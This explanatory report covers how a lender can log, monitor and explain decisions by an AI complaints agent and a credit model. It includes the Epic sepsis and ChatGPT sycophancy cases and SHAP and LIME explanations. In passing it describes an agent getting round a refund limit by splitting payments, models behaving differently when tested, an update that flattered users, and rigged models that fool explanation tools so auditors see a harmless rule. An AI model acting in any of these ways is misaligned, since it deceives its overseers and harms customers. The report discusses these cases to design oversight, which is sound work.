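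Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a particular detail, and none of the relevant records contains it, no one can determine from the log whether the system followed the rule. Storing more events of the same kind doesn't help. They concede that the result is not deep, but the lender can use it before launch to decide what to log. For example, if the agent may not refund more than £100 without checking for an earlier refund on the same account, the team can list the details needed to test that rule, such as the amount, the account, the time of the check and its result, and make sure that the log will contain them.

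Failed attempts are easy to leave out of a log. Suppose the agent tries to refund £350, the payment system rejects the amount, and the agent then makes two refunds of £175. If the log holds only successful payments, a reviewer sees two ordinary refunds below the limit. If it also holds the rejected attempt, the reviewer can see that the agent got round the limit. Nian and colleagues found that existing traces rarely identify retries, approvals and handovers as separate stages.

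Ren and colleagues listed ten kinds of evidence that a reviewer would need and looked for them in research on trading agents. No study recorded all ten. Researchers most often kept the agent's own reasoning and stated confidence. They least often reran a decision on identical inputs, and next least often kept evidence from outside the agent's control, such as a broker's records. The survey covers published research, some of which Ren and colleagues could read only in summary, so it doesn't measure what banks store. But it suggests that people tend to keep what is easiest to capture, which is also the weakest evidence. In an invented example, the agent reports holding 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800. Similarly, when an agent says it has paid a refund, the lender should check the payment system's record.

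### Traces and a common format

Engineers join these records into traces. Each step in a trace is a "span", with a name, a start and end time, and a link to the step that triggered it. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) explain in *Traccia*, a description of their own company's product, that the spans form a branching tree. For one complaint, the top span covers the whole task, and the spans below it might record a call to the language model, an account lookup, the retrieval of the refund policy, another call to the model and a payment. A reviewer who finds that the lookup returned the wrong customer's account can see which later steps followed from it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) compares this with tracing a request through cloud services, except that the reviewer is reconstructing the path to a decision.

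OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how software reports on its own operation, has drafted common names for the contents of AI traces. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for the agent's version, the conversation, the randomness setting, the model requested and the model that responded. The last two can differ because a company may request a model by its general name and get a particular dated version.

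The default settings leave out much of what the lender needs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises software makers not to capture instructions, messages or outputs unless the user turns this on, because they are often large and sensitive. Recording retrieved documents and the details and results of tool calls is also optional. A lender that accepted the defaults would have traces of 10,000 complaints a month without the text of the complaints or the refund amounts. The accountable executive should ask to see the complete trace of one real refund, but doesn't need to know the field names. For sensitive material in live systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, under tighter access, with a reference to it in the trace.

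The conventions are unfinished. They moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). Ren and colleagues add that the conventions contain nothing specific to finance, such as a field for when a piece of information became available. The lender would have to add its own fields, including one for the version of its refund policy.

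### Protecting the record

A record is poor evidence if the people or systems under review can rewrite it. Nian and colleagues describe four levels of protection. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. The second is an append-only log, which accepts new entries but prevents anyone from deleting or reordering old ones. The third adds hashes, which are short codes calculated from each record. Changing one character of a record produces a completely different hash. Each new entry includes the hash of the one before, so if someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. At the highest level, a digital signature lets an outsider check the records without trusting the organization's own system.

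Someone with full control of an unsigned log could alter an entry and recalculate every later hash. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a defence: storing the hashes in a separate public log or ledger. It also reports that the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards institute, wants logs that agent systems cannot tamper with. At the lender, the agent should never have permission to edit or delete its own records.

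These protections can add little delay. Nian and colleagues describe a tool that checks each action before it happens and writes a signed, hash-chained record. It typically added 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. But the signature shows only that no one has changed the record since it was written. If the agent wrote that a customer had agreed to a partial refund when she had not, the lender's record would be false even though its signature was valid.

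### What full records leave unsolved

Even a complete record of what happened does not explain why. The record may include the agent's written reasoning, but Ren and colleagues rank this lowest among their kinds of evidence, much as an auditor would treat management's own account. Even finding the step where a process went wrong can be hard. Ren and colleagues cite a test on failed runs by groups of agents, in which the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2%.

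Rerunning a past case works well for the credit model, because the same version with the same inputs should give the same score. The lender could rerun 200 old decisions every month, and any mismatch would show that its records were missing something. Rerunning works badly for the agent, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. OpenTelemetry's conventions include a "seed" that engineers can fix to reduce this randomness, but describe it only as making the same result "more likely". The provider may also have replaced the model since. If the lender reruns a complaint refused in June and the agent pays in 13 of 20 runs, the lender learns that the present agent treats such cases inconsistently, but not why the agent refused in June.

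Keeping full records also puts privacy at risk. Complaints describe illnesses, bereavements and family disputes, and each extra copy is one more thing that staff can misuse or thieves can steal. For a company of the lender's size, this matters more than the cost of storage. If a full trace takes up 200 kilobytes, 10,000 complaints a month add up to 2 gigabytes, and two years of them would fit on a cheap memory stick. A company with millions of conversations a day would have significant storage costs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests encrypting particular fields, limiting access by purpose and managing how long records are kept. If a hash chain contains only the hashes and the messages are stored elsewhere, the lender can delete a message on schedule without breaking the chain.

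Finally, storing every record does not ensure that anyone can find a single case. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a security team that has plenty of logs but cannot reconstruct what an agent did, because the logs are unstructured, incomplete and scattered across systems. It proposes that each record identify who acted, with what authority, on what, under which policy and with what result. The lender also needs one complaint number that appears in the agent's records, the account system, the payment system and the letter. A simple way to test this is to pick a customer at random and ask someone outside the team to assemble the whole case within a day.

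Staff also need to search in the other direction, from a faulty input to the decisions it affected. Suppose a page of the refund policy contained a mistake for one week. The agent handled about 2,300 complaints that week but retrieved the faulty page in only 280 of them. If the traces record which documents the agent retrieved, staff can reopen those 280 cases. If not, they must reread all 2,300 or leave some customers underpaid. Ren and colleagues consider it an open problem to trace every decision that a corrupted input affected, particularly when an agent stores the error in its memory and uses it again weeks later.

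### Evidence that the provider holds

Jankov and Piernot point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that the company that owes a customer an explanation often lacks the evidence to give one. They write that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, settings or thresholds behind a particular result. The missing information may belong to several suppliers, or no one may have kept it.

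The lender can do part of the work without anyone's permission, because the agent reads accounts and pays refunds through the lender's own systems. The lender can record every request, amount and result as it arrives. These records are stronger evidence than the agent's report of the same events. But they don't show which version of the model was running, what instructions the provider had added to the lender's, or what the agent wrote before it acted.

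*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the job between the two sides. Developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool use, outputs and reasoning, while deployers should configure it for their own setting and protect it against tampering. This is guidance, so a buyer that wants to rely on it needs a contract. The lender's should cover at least the following:

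- The provider sends the full trace of every complaint to the lender's own storage each day, including failed attempts. Access to a dashboard is not enough, because it may end with the contract.
- Each trace identifies the exact versions of the model and the provider's instructions, and the provider keeps a dated list of changes.
- The provider keeps any evidence it cannot hand over for as long as the lender keeps its own record of the decision, even if the contract ends sooner.
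- The provider answers questions about a particular case within five working days, since the lender normally has only a month to respond when customers ask for their data.
- The provider will show disputed trade secrets to a regulator or court that has to decide how much the customer may see.
- The provider obtains the same commitments from any company whose model or service it relies on.

Recovering this evidence later is much harder. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical marks in text as agents write it, so that an auditor can work out which agent wrote which part. After the researchers removed all the agents' identities, the method still attributed 21% to 24% correctly, compared with at most 4% for the alternatives. The method cannot show whether an agent followed a rule, and it works only if someone added the marks beforehand.

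A small lender may not have the bargaining power to get all of these terms. If the provider refuses to identify the model version or release the traces, the lender can still buy the agent for a narrower job, such as drafting replies, and have its own staff decide the refunds. That way, the lender keeps the evidence for each payment.

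## Checking whether a model still behaves as approved

Checking whether a system still works as it did when the company approved it requires comparing records of its decisions with evidence from that time. Drift is a change in a model's inputs, outputs or accuracy since approval, and it can happen even if nobody changes the model. The example lender's credit model has stayed the same since 3 March, but its applicants and the economy keep changing. The complaints agent may itself change overnight when its provider updates it.

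### Comparing today's applicants with earlier ones

Borrowers who default usually take months to do so. Lenders therefore start with a quicker check, which is whether today's applicants still resemble the people whose records went into the model. The customary measure is the population stability index. The lender sorts credit scores into bands, finds the share of applicants in each band at approval and now, and adds up the following quantity across the bands, where ln is the natural logarithm:

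(share now − share then) × ln(share now ÷ share then)

| Score band | Share then | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Lower middle | 30% | 25% | 0.009 |
| Upper middle | 30% | 35% | 0.008 |
| Highest | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.127 |

A band adds nothing to the index if its share stays the same and a positive amount if its share rises or falls, so changes in different bands can't cancel out. By convention, an index below 0.10 means no substantial change, and 0.25 or more means a substantial change. The lender's index of 0.127 is between the two.

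These cutoffs are only a convention, and no theory shows that a credit model starts to fail at 0.25. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, point out that the cutoffs ignore the number of applicants and bands. Chance would produce an index of 0.127 or higher about one time in 20 with 60 applicants, but could not plausibly do so with 20,000. Standard statistical tests have the opposite weakness, because with enough data they detect changes too small to matter. In an example with 100,000 customers, a shift from 50% men to 50.5% was enough to fail one of these tests.

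The index also doesn't show the direction of a change. In the table, 2,000 fewer applicants a month fall in the lowest band. If the shares had moved the other way, with 2,000 more people in the lowest band and 2,000 fewer in the highest, the index would still be 0.127. du Pisanie and colleagues suggest a simpler measure, the overlap between the two sets of shares. The lender calculates it by adding up the smaller of the two shares in each band. Here it is 85%, so the change amounts to 3,000 applications a month landing in a different band. An executive will probably find that easier to judge than 0.127, but will still need the table to see the direction.

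The lender should run the same calculation on each input to the model, because changes in the inputs can offset each other. If more applicants are self-employed, which lowers scores, and more own their homes, which raises them, the scores may hardly move. An input can also change without any change in applicants' finances. Suppose a new lender checks everybody's credit file for a marketing campaign. Every applicant now has an extra credit enquiry on file, and a model that counts enquiries rates them all as riskier. The index would rise just as it would if riskier people had started applying, so someone has to find out why it rose.

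Changes in how applicants' circumstances relate to repayment, which specialists call concept drift, don't affect the index. If rents rise sharply, people with the same jobs, debts and payment histories as last year's applicants may default more often. Their scores would be the same as last year's, so the index would be close to zero. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources and found only two that monitored concept drift.

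### Waiting for the loans to go bad

The lender needs outcomes analysis to detect concept drift. Suppose it approves 10,000 applicants in a month and the model predicts that 5% of them, or 500, will default within a year. If 650 default, the model's prediction was too low, since chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 50.

The drawback is that by the time a full year's results are in, the lender has approved another 120,000 borrowers with the same model. For an earlier indication, it can compare the share of new borrowers who miss a payment in their first three months with the share of earlier borrowers who did. That would probably reveal a sudden problem, such as a fault in the income data, but not one that appears only after borrowers have used up their savings.

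Refused applicants never get a loan to repay, so the repayment results don't include them. If the model wrongly refuses people who have just changed jobs, its record among approved borrowers may still look excellent. The lender could approve a few hundred randomly chosen applicants from just below the cut-off and see how many repay. It would lose money on some of them but get direct evidence about people it normally refuses.

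The lender's response to a score can also change whether the borrower defaults. If the lender gives low-scoring borrowers smaller loans, fewer of them will default, and the model will seem to have overestimated their risk.

Managers should repeat the comparison for different groups of customers. Suppose the model predicts a 5% default rate for everyone, and 1,000 of the 10,000 borrowers are self-employed. If 100 of them default instead of the expected 50, and 400 of the other 9,000 default instead of 450, the total still matches the predicted 500. Yet the lender has given many self-employed people loans they couldn't afford. It can find this only if it records who is self-employed. For small groups, it may have to combine several months of data, because eight defaults among 100 borrowers would prove little if five were expected.

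### A hospital model tested by outsiders

Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to hospitals, developed a model that scored patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a study that checked its scores against nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019.

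Researchers measured how often Epic's sepsis model gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. When the model raised an alert, the patient had a 12% chance of having sepsis during the rest of the stay, so staff would have to examine eight patients to find one case. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the model raised alerts for 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Doctors gave 60% of those missed patients timely antibiotics anyway.

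The two accuracy figures differed mainly because Epic and the Michigan team defined success differently. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one American health authorities use, and excluded scores the model produced after a clinician had acted. Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but its definition was of little use to hospitals or patients.

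The lender could have the same problem with its agent. A provider might advertise that the agent resolves 95% of complaints correctly, and count a complaint as resolved if the customer doesn't write again within 30 days. Some of those customers will have given up. Before relying on the figure, the lender should ask how the provider defined a correct resolution, then apply its own definition to its own complaints.

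The sepsis model was also affected by drift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, and staff had to deal with all of them. Nurses at Michigan complained, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020. The study didn't measure whether the extra alerts were wrong. Some may have been right, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker.

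Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. The new version was clearly better, scoring 82% to 92% on the same measure of accuracy, while the original scored 65% to 84% on the same patients. But alerts remain a burden. When the alert level was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

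Even these results may somewhat overstate the model's accuracy. Doctors who see an alert may order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis, which could help a false alert count as correct. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They didn't test whether the model saved lives.

According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 still used the first. Publishing a poor result evidently did not get the old model replaced everywhere, because someone at each hospital had to act on it.

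### Rerunning fixed cases after an update

The lender can keep a set of, say, 500 past complaints with answers that its specialists have agreed on. When the agent's provider releases a new version, the lender can run it on all of them to look for faults before customers use it.

Staff should compare the results case by case, because similar totals can hide a serious problem. If the old version got 480 right and the new one gets 478, the update may have fixed ten cases and broken 12, and all 12 could involve bereaved customers. Staff should also run each case several times because the agent's answers vary.

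A fixed set of tests covers only the problems someone thought to include. Passing them may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because some models can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently when they are, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to the model behind ChatGPT that had passed far more checks than most companies could run, but it made the model too flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for the kinds of answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

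Before the release, OpenAI's tests on saved questions generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery but had no release test for it, and went ahead because of the positive user results.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had shown that ChatGPT was flattering people, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

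OpenAI's user trial measured thumbs-up ratings, among other measures, but the new training had rewarded the model for earning those ratings. That made the trial a poor check on the change, because a model trained to please people will probably get good ratings from them. OpenAI published no scores from the tests or the trial, so outsiders can't tell how strong the early warnings were.

The lender would make the same mistake if it approved updates to its agent on customer satisfaction alone. An update that led the agent to pay undeserved refunds would pass easily. The lender also needs a measure that such an update would worsen, such as the share of refunds its policy doesn't support.

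OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and let behaviour problems block a release even when the numbers looked good. A lender could similarly have an experienced complaints handler read 50 replies from each new version, and let that person delay the update if the replies seem wrong in a way that no test measures.

### Reading a random sample

People can notice faults that no one has written a test for, but they can read only some of the cases. Suppose complaints staff read 300 of the month's 10,000 cases, chosen at random, and find no errors. If the agent were getting 1% of complaints wrong, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.99^300) that all 300 were correct. So the true error rate could still be about 1%, or 100 cases a month.

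If staff find no errors in a sample, the highest plausible error rate is roughly three divided by the number of cases they read. For 300 cases, that is 1%, and the reading takes 75 hours at 15 minutes a case. Lowering the highest plausible rate to 0.1%, or ten cases a month, would require staff to read 3,000 cases without finding an error. That would take 750 hours, about a month's full-time work for five people.

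The shortcut assumes that the readers spot every error. If they miss half, the true error rate could be as high as about 2% even when a sample of 300 looks clean. The result also applies only to the agent's customers as a whole. The sample would include about 18 of the 600 customers a month who write in poor English, and even if all 18 cases were clean, the error rate in that group could be as high as about 15%. A manager worried about those customers should order a separate sample of them.

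Staff should also read cases that look suspicious, such as two refunds to the same account in a day, but leave them out of the error rate because they are not typical. Customer surveys have a similar problem. One participant in the workshops behind the NIST report warned that people tend to ignore automatic surveys unless they are unhappy.

### Monitors that check every case

An automated monitor is software, often another model, that checks a system's outputs or actions and raises alerts. Some monitors apply fixed rules, such as flagging any account that receives two refunds in a week. Others use a language model to check whether each reply follows the refund policy. A monitor can check all 10,000 complaints within the day, which no affordable team of people could do.

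Suppose 50 of those 10,000 complaints contain a serious fault, and the monitor catches 90% of the faulty cases and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. It finds 45 faults and misses five, but it also flags 199 of the 9,950 sound cases. Staff therefore receive 244 alerts, and fewer than one in five identifies a real fault.

The share of alerts that are real falls as the agent improves. If an update cut the serious faults from 50 to five, the same monitor would raise about 204 alerts, and only four or five would be real. Staff might wrongly conclude that the monitor had broken.

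The lender also needs to know whether the monitor catches 90% of faults. It can test this by having someone other than the monitor's developers write 100 faulty replies, mixing them into a copy of the month's cases and counting how many the monitor flags. This would be more useful than checking a random sample of unflagged cases. With five missed faults among 9,756 unflagged cases, a sample of 300 would probably contain none of them. If the monitor uses the same language model as the agent, both may well misread the same sentence of the refund policy, so the faulty replies should include that kind of mistake.

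Buyers can't rely on published evidence to judge whether a monitoring tool works. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation and 24 reported tests on stored data or in controlled conditions. Only nine reported an evaluation in a live system. The evidence was weakest for generative AI, where most of it came from vendors and other non-academic sources. A lender that buys an untested tool should expect to do the testing itself, though the review doesn't show that such tools fail.

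### Who sets the thresholds

Most monitors give each case a score, and someone has to decide how high a score must be to raise an alert. A lower threshold catches more faults but raises more false alarms. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the choice for the lender's 50 faulty cases might look like this.

| Threshold | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real | Staff time a month |
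|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 49 | 1 | 796 | 6% | 141 hours |
| Middle | 45 | 5 | 199 | 18% | 41 hours |
| High | 35 | 15 | 50 | 41% | 14 hours |

Engineers can produce this table, but they shouldn't choose the threshold, because the accountable executive has to answer for that decision. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one protects four more customers a month and takes another 100 hours of staff time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how badly a serious fault hurts someone. The high threshold may be good enough if a typical fault is a refund that is £20 too small, but even the low one may not be enough if it is a reply that dismisses someone who has mentioned suicide.

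Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a way to measure changes in a credit model's applicants. The business chooses how much change to tolerate, and tolerates less the more it could lose if the model were inaccurate. This is a better basis for a limit than 0.10 or 0.25, though it takes more thought.

A company can't safely copy another company's threshold. In the 2026 sepsis study, catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 out of 100 in one health system and 37 in another. The lender should set its first thresholds using its own past cases and review them after a few months. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026), a framework drawn from workshops with companies and public agencies, treats even release thresholds as provisional because a system's value becomes clear only in real use.

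A threshold is of little use unless someone has to act when the system crosses it. Participants at the NIST workshops asked for limits that would trigger a review or correction, and one complained that the plan was unclear once a monitor had found an anomaly. The lender could require an analyst to explain the change within two weeks if the index exceeds 0.10, and the chief credit officer to decide in writing whether to keep using the model if it exceeds 0.25. Independent reviewers should approve any change to these limits so that the team running the model can't avoid a warning by raising the threshold.

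Badly set thresholds lead to alarm fatigue, in which people receive so many false alarms that they stop taking alerts seriously. Naveed and colleagues list alarm fatigue among the known problems of monitoring. Staff may complain openly, as the Michigan nurses did, but the signs are often in the alert records: staff leave alerts unopened for days or close them within seconds, nearly every closure gives the same reason, or someone switches off a noisy rule without leaving a note.

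A fall in confirmed faults is hard to interpret. If staff confirmed 45 faults in January and only 12 in June, from about the same number of alerts, the agent may have improved, or staff may have stopped reading the alerts properly. The lender can find out by adding 20 known faults to the queue without telling staff and counting how many they confirm.

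## Explaining one decision of a scoring model

Monitoring shows the lender how its credit model treats applicants as a whole. A refused applicant wants to know what counted against their own application, and in the EU has a right to an explanation. If the model is too complex to read, the lender has to compute a post-hoc explanation. The usual methods are Shapley values, local approximation and counterfactuals. They explain different things about a decision, so a reader needs to know which method produced the explanation.

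### Dividing up the risk with Shapley values

Suppose the credit model predicts a 30% risk that an applicant will default, and the lender refuses anyone above 20%. For simplicity, assume the model uses only income and missed payments. The table gives the prediction with neither fact known, with one known, and with both known.

| Facts known | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Income | 14% |
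| Missed payments | 22% |
| Both | 30% |

Together, the two facts raise the prediction by 20 points, but the contribution of each depends on which comes first. If income comes first, it adds 4 points and missed payments add the remaining 16. If missed payments come first, they add 12 and income adds 8. The Shapley value is the average over every possible order:

- Income: (4 + 8) ÷ 2 = 6 points
- Missed payments: (16 + 12) ÷ 2 = 14 points

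The contributions always add up to the whole rise, here 20 points. Lloyd Shapley devised the calculation in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. SHAP is the most widely adopted software for applying it to models, according to Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. For a model with *d* facts, the Shapley value of fact *i* is

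φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *d*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *S* is a group of the other facts, |*S*| is the number of facts in it, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction based on those facts alone. The sum runs over every such group. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in *S* come before fact *i*. With 20 facts there are more than a million combinations for each applicant, so SHAP usually estimates the answer from a sample.

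A model normally can't run with the income left blank, so the software fills the gap with other people's incomes and averages the predictions. The result depends on whose incomes it uses. If the lender compares the applicant only with people it approved, the starting prediction might be 5%, rising to 11% with income alone and 14% with missed payments alone. For the same applicant and the same model, missed payments would still account for 14 points, but income would now account for 11 instead of 6. Both sets of figures are correct, but the first compares the applicant with everyone who applied, and the second with people who got a loan. A refused applicant probably wants the second comparison.

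### Approximating the model near one applicant

LIME, another popular program, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case. As Slack, Hilgard and colleagues explain in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), LIME makes many altered copies of the application and gets the model's prediction for each. It then fits a weighted sum of the facts to those predictions, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. For this applicant, the result might be that each missed payment adds 5 points of risk and each extra £1,000 of income removes 1 point.

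These figures are rates of change, so LIME's 5 points per missed payment isn't comparable with SHAP's 14 points for missed payments as a whole. The formula may also be badly wrong for someone with a very different income. LIME alters the copies at random, so a second run can give a different answer. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeated runs than SHAP.

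### Finding what would have changed the result

A counterfactual is a change to the facts that would have reversed the decision. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a refused applicant who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. For the lender's applicant, software might search for small changes that bring the predicted risk below 20% and find these:

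- no missed payments (13%)
- £12,000 more income (19%)
- one fewer missed payment and £6,000 more income (19%)

Counterfactuals are easy to check, because the lender can put the new facts into the same version of the model and see whether the decision changes. They are also close to what the EU's highest court suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case. But someone has to choose which counterfactual goes in the letter, and Rudin points out that the smallest change differs from person to person. Earning £12,000 more may be realistic for a part-time worker who is about to go full time and impossible for a pensioner. An applicant who makes the change may still be refused, because the lender may have replaced the model by then.

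### What these explanations leave out

The 14 points for missed payments describe the model's calculation, not what makes people default, and they may not cover everything that influenced the decision. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, combined five models into one credit model and trained it on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. A past default was among the strongest signs of risk in a simple weighted-sum model of the same data, but it came 16th out of 17 in the SHAP ranking for the combined model. The combined model relied on each loan's grade, which already reflected the borrower's credit history. A refusal letter based on that ranking would leave out the past default, even though the default had affected the result through the grade.

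Discrimination can be just as hard to see. The chart can show a long bar for postcode, but not whether postcode is standing in for ethnicity. Sex can have a short bar even when the model uses occupation in a way that disadvantages women. To check for discrimination, the lender has to compare results across groups.

An applicant can't use Shapley values as advice either. The 6 points for income come from comparing this applicant with other people and averaging over two orders, so they don't measure how much a pay rise would help.

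A SHAP value can also be zero for the only fact that determined the output. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no facts, A and B. If A is yes, the model's output is always 1. If A is no, the output is 1.5 when B is yes and −0.5 when B is no. When both are yes, A alone determines the output. But learning A first raises the average prediction from 0.75 to 1, and learning A after B lowers it from 1.25 to 1. These effects cancel out, so A gets a SHAP value of zero, while B, which made no difference, gets 0.25.

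They built this example to expose the flaw, so it doesn't show how often real credit models behave this way. Their proposed fix keeps Shapley's averaging but replaces the average predictions with a logical test of which facts are enough to guarantee the result.

### Different explanations of the same decision

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed, more so on German credit data with 20 facts per person than on criminal justice data with seven. They also asked practitioners which explanation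 they would trust. In 86% of answers, the practitioners either applied an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know.

Explanation programs still disagree. In Pratama and Tseng's study, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important facts but ranked them very differently. LIME's top fact was 11th in SHAP's ranking. A lender that lists its "main reasons" in order would therefore send different letters depending on which program it used.

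Even a single method can explain an unchanged model's decision differently, depending on how the data is prepared. Hwang and colleagues found that age was the most important factor for one person, but it fell to fifth when they grouped ages into 12 bands before running SHAP. Across their tests, such changes moved age by as much as 20 places, and where age had ranked first, it often fell by three to five. Merging certain racial categories reduced the importance of race to nearly zero. An analyst might make any of these changes just to tidy a chart, but a company worried about a lawsuit might also use them to make age or race look less important.

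*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* repeats the banding test under six conditions. In 45% to 94% of cases, the SHAP value for age changed greatly while the predicted class stayed the same. The paper also proves that running SHAP on banded ages is the same as explaining the model's answer after rounding the ages of the person and everyone they are compared with, so the calculation is correct but applies to someone of a slightly different age.

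### Models built to look innocent

SHAP and LIME both work by feeding the model altered applications, many of which don't resemble any real person's. One might combine an age of 19 with 30 years of employment. Slack and colleagues exploited this by training a detector to distinguish real applications from altered ones. Their rigged model discriminated on real applications but applied a harmless rule to altered ones, so the explanation tools mostly reported the harmless rule.

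In one test with data on 1,000 German loan applicants, the underlying model based its decisions only on sex. After the researchers disguised it, LIME ranked a harmless fact about the loan as the most important factor for 91% of the applicants tested. SHAP did the same for 85%, but the disguised model used in the SHAP test matched the underlying model's decisions only 80% of the time.

Researchers have since found partial defences. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) recreates such attacks on credit and criminal justice models and describes its explanation method as immune to some of them. But *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, cites a proof that a company can still hide unfairness from an auditor who relies on post-hoc explanations, even if the auditor can also see the model's predictions, so the auditor needs to inspect the model itself.

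A lender that suspects a model it bought was rigged this way should compare approval rates and repayment among real applicants. A rigged model can produce fair decisions on artificial cases, but its bias has no effect unless its decisions about real applicants are unfair. The example lender built its own credit model, so it should worry more about an analyst's careless choice of age bands than about a hidden detector.

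### Testing the explanation

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a test that the lender could run. If an explanation accurately describes how a model uses each fact, adding up those effects should roughly reproduce the model's predictions for new people. They tried this with four explanation methods on 13 real datasets. SHAP did best on real data in which the facts were related, as income and home ownership usually are. They also deliberately damaged some explanations and found that certain popular quality measures gave better scores to the damaged versions. Their test measures how much information an explanation contains, but not whether an applicant or underwriter would understand it.

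Lenders that use a language model to turn the figures into a letter also need to check the letter against the figures. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the SHAP and LIME results for someone with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow $92,000. The credit model put the risk of default at 94%, mainly because of the size of the loan. The language model wrote a fluent paragraph that omitted the loan's size and attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and plans for the money, all of which had *lowered* the predicted risk.

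This was a single case with a 2.7-billion-parameter model, so it can't establish a failure rate, and a 2026 frontier model would probably do much better. But lenders can easily guard against such errors, whatever the model's size. Software can check that every fact in the letter was on the list, that the letter correctly says whether each one raised or lowered the score, and that it includes the biggest factor. If the letter fails, the lender can send a standard template with the facts filled in.

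### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Experiments give little sign that imperfect explanations help staff notice when a model is wrong. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) asked 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, to judge cases using a model's score, either alone or with one of eight kinds of Shapley chart. Across 3,735 reviews, none of the charts reliably improved accuracy, but three made people substantially more confident. Several of the researchers work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company that had no obvious reason to want this result.

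*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations of AI advice. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be chance. So explanations can improve overall results when a model is usually right, without helping anyone catch its mistakes. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites evidence that people treat the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence and don't weigh its content, which is one possible reason for this result.

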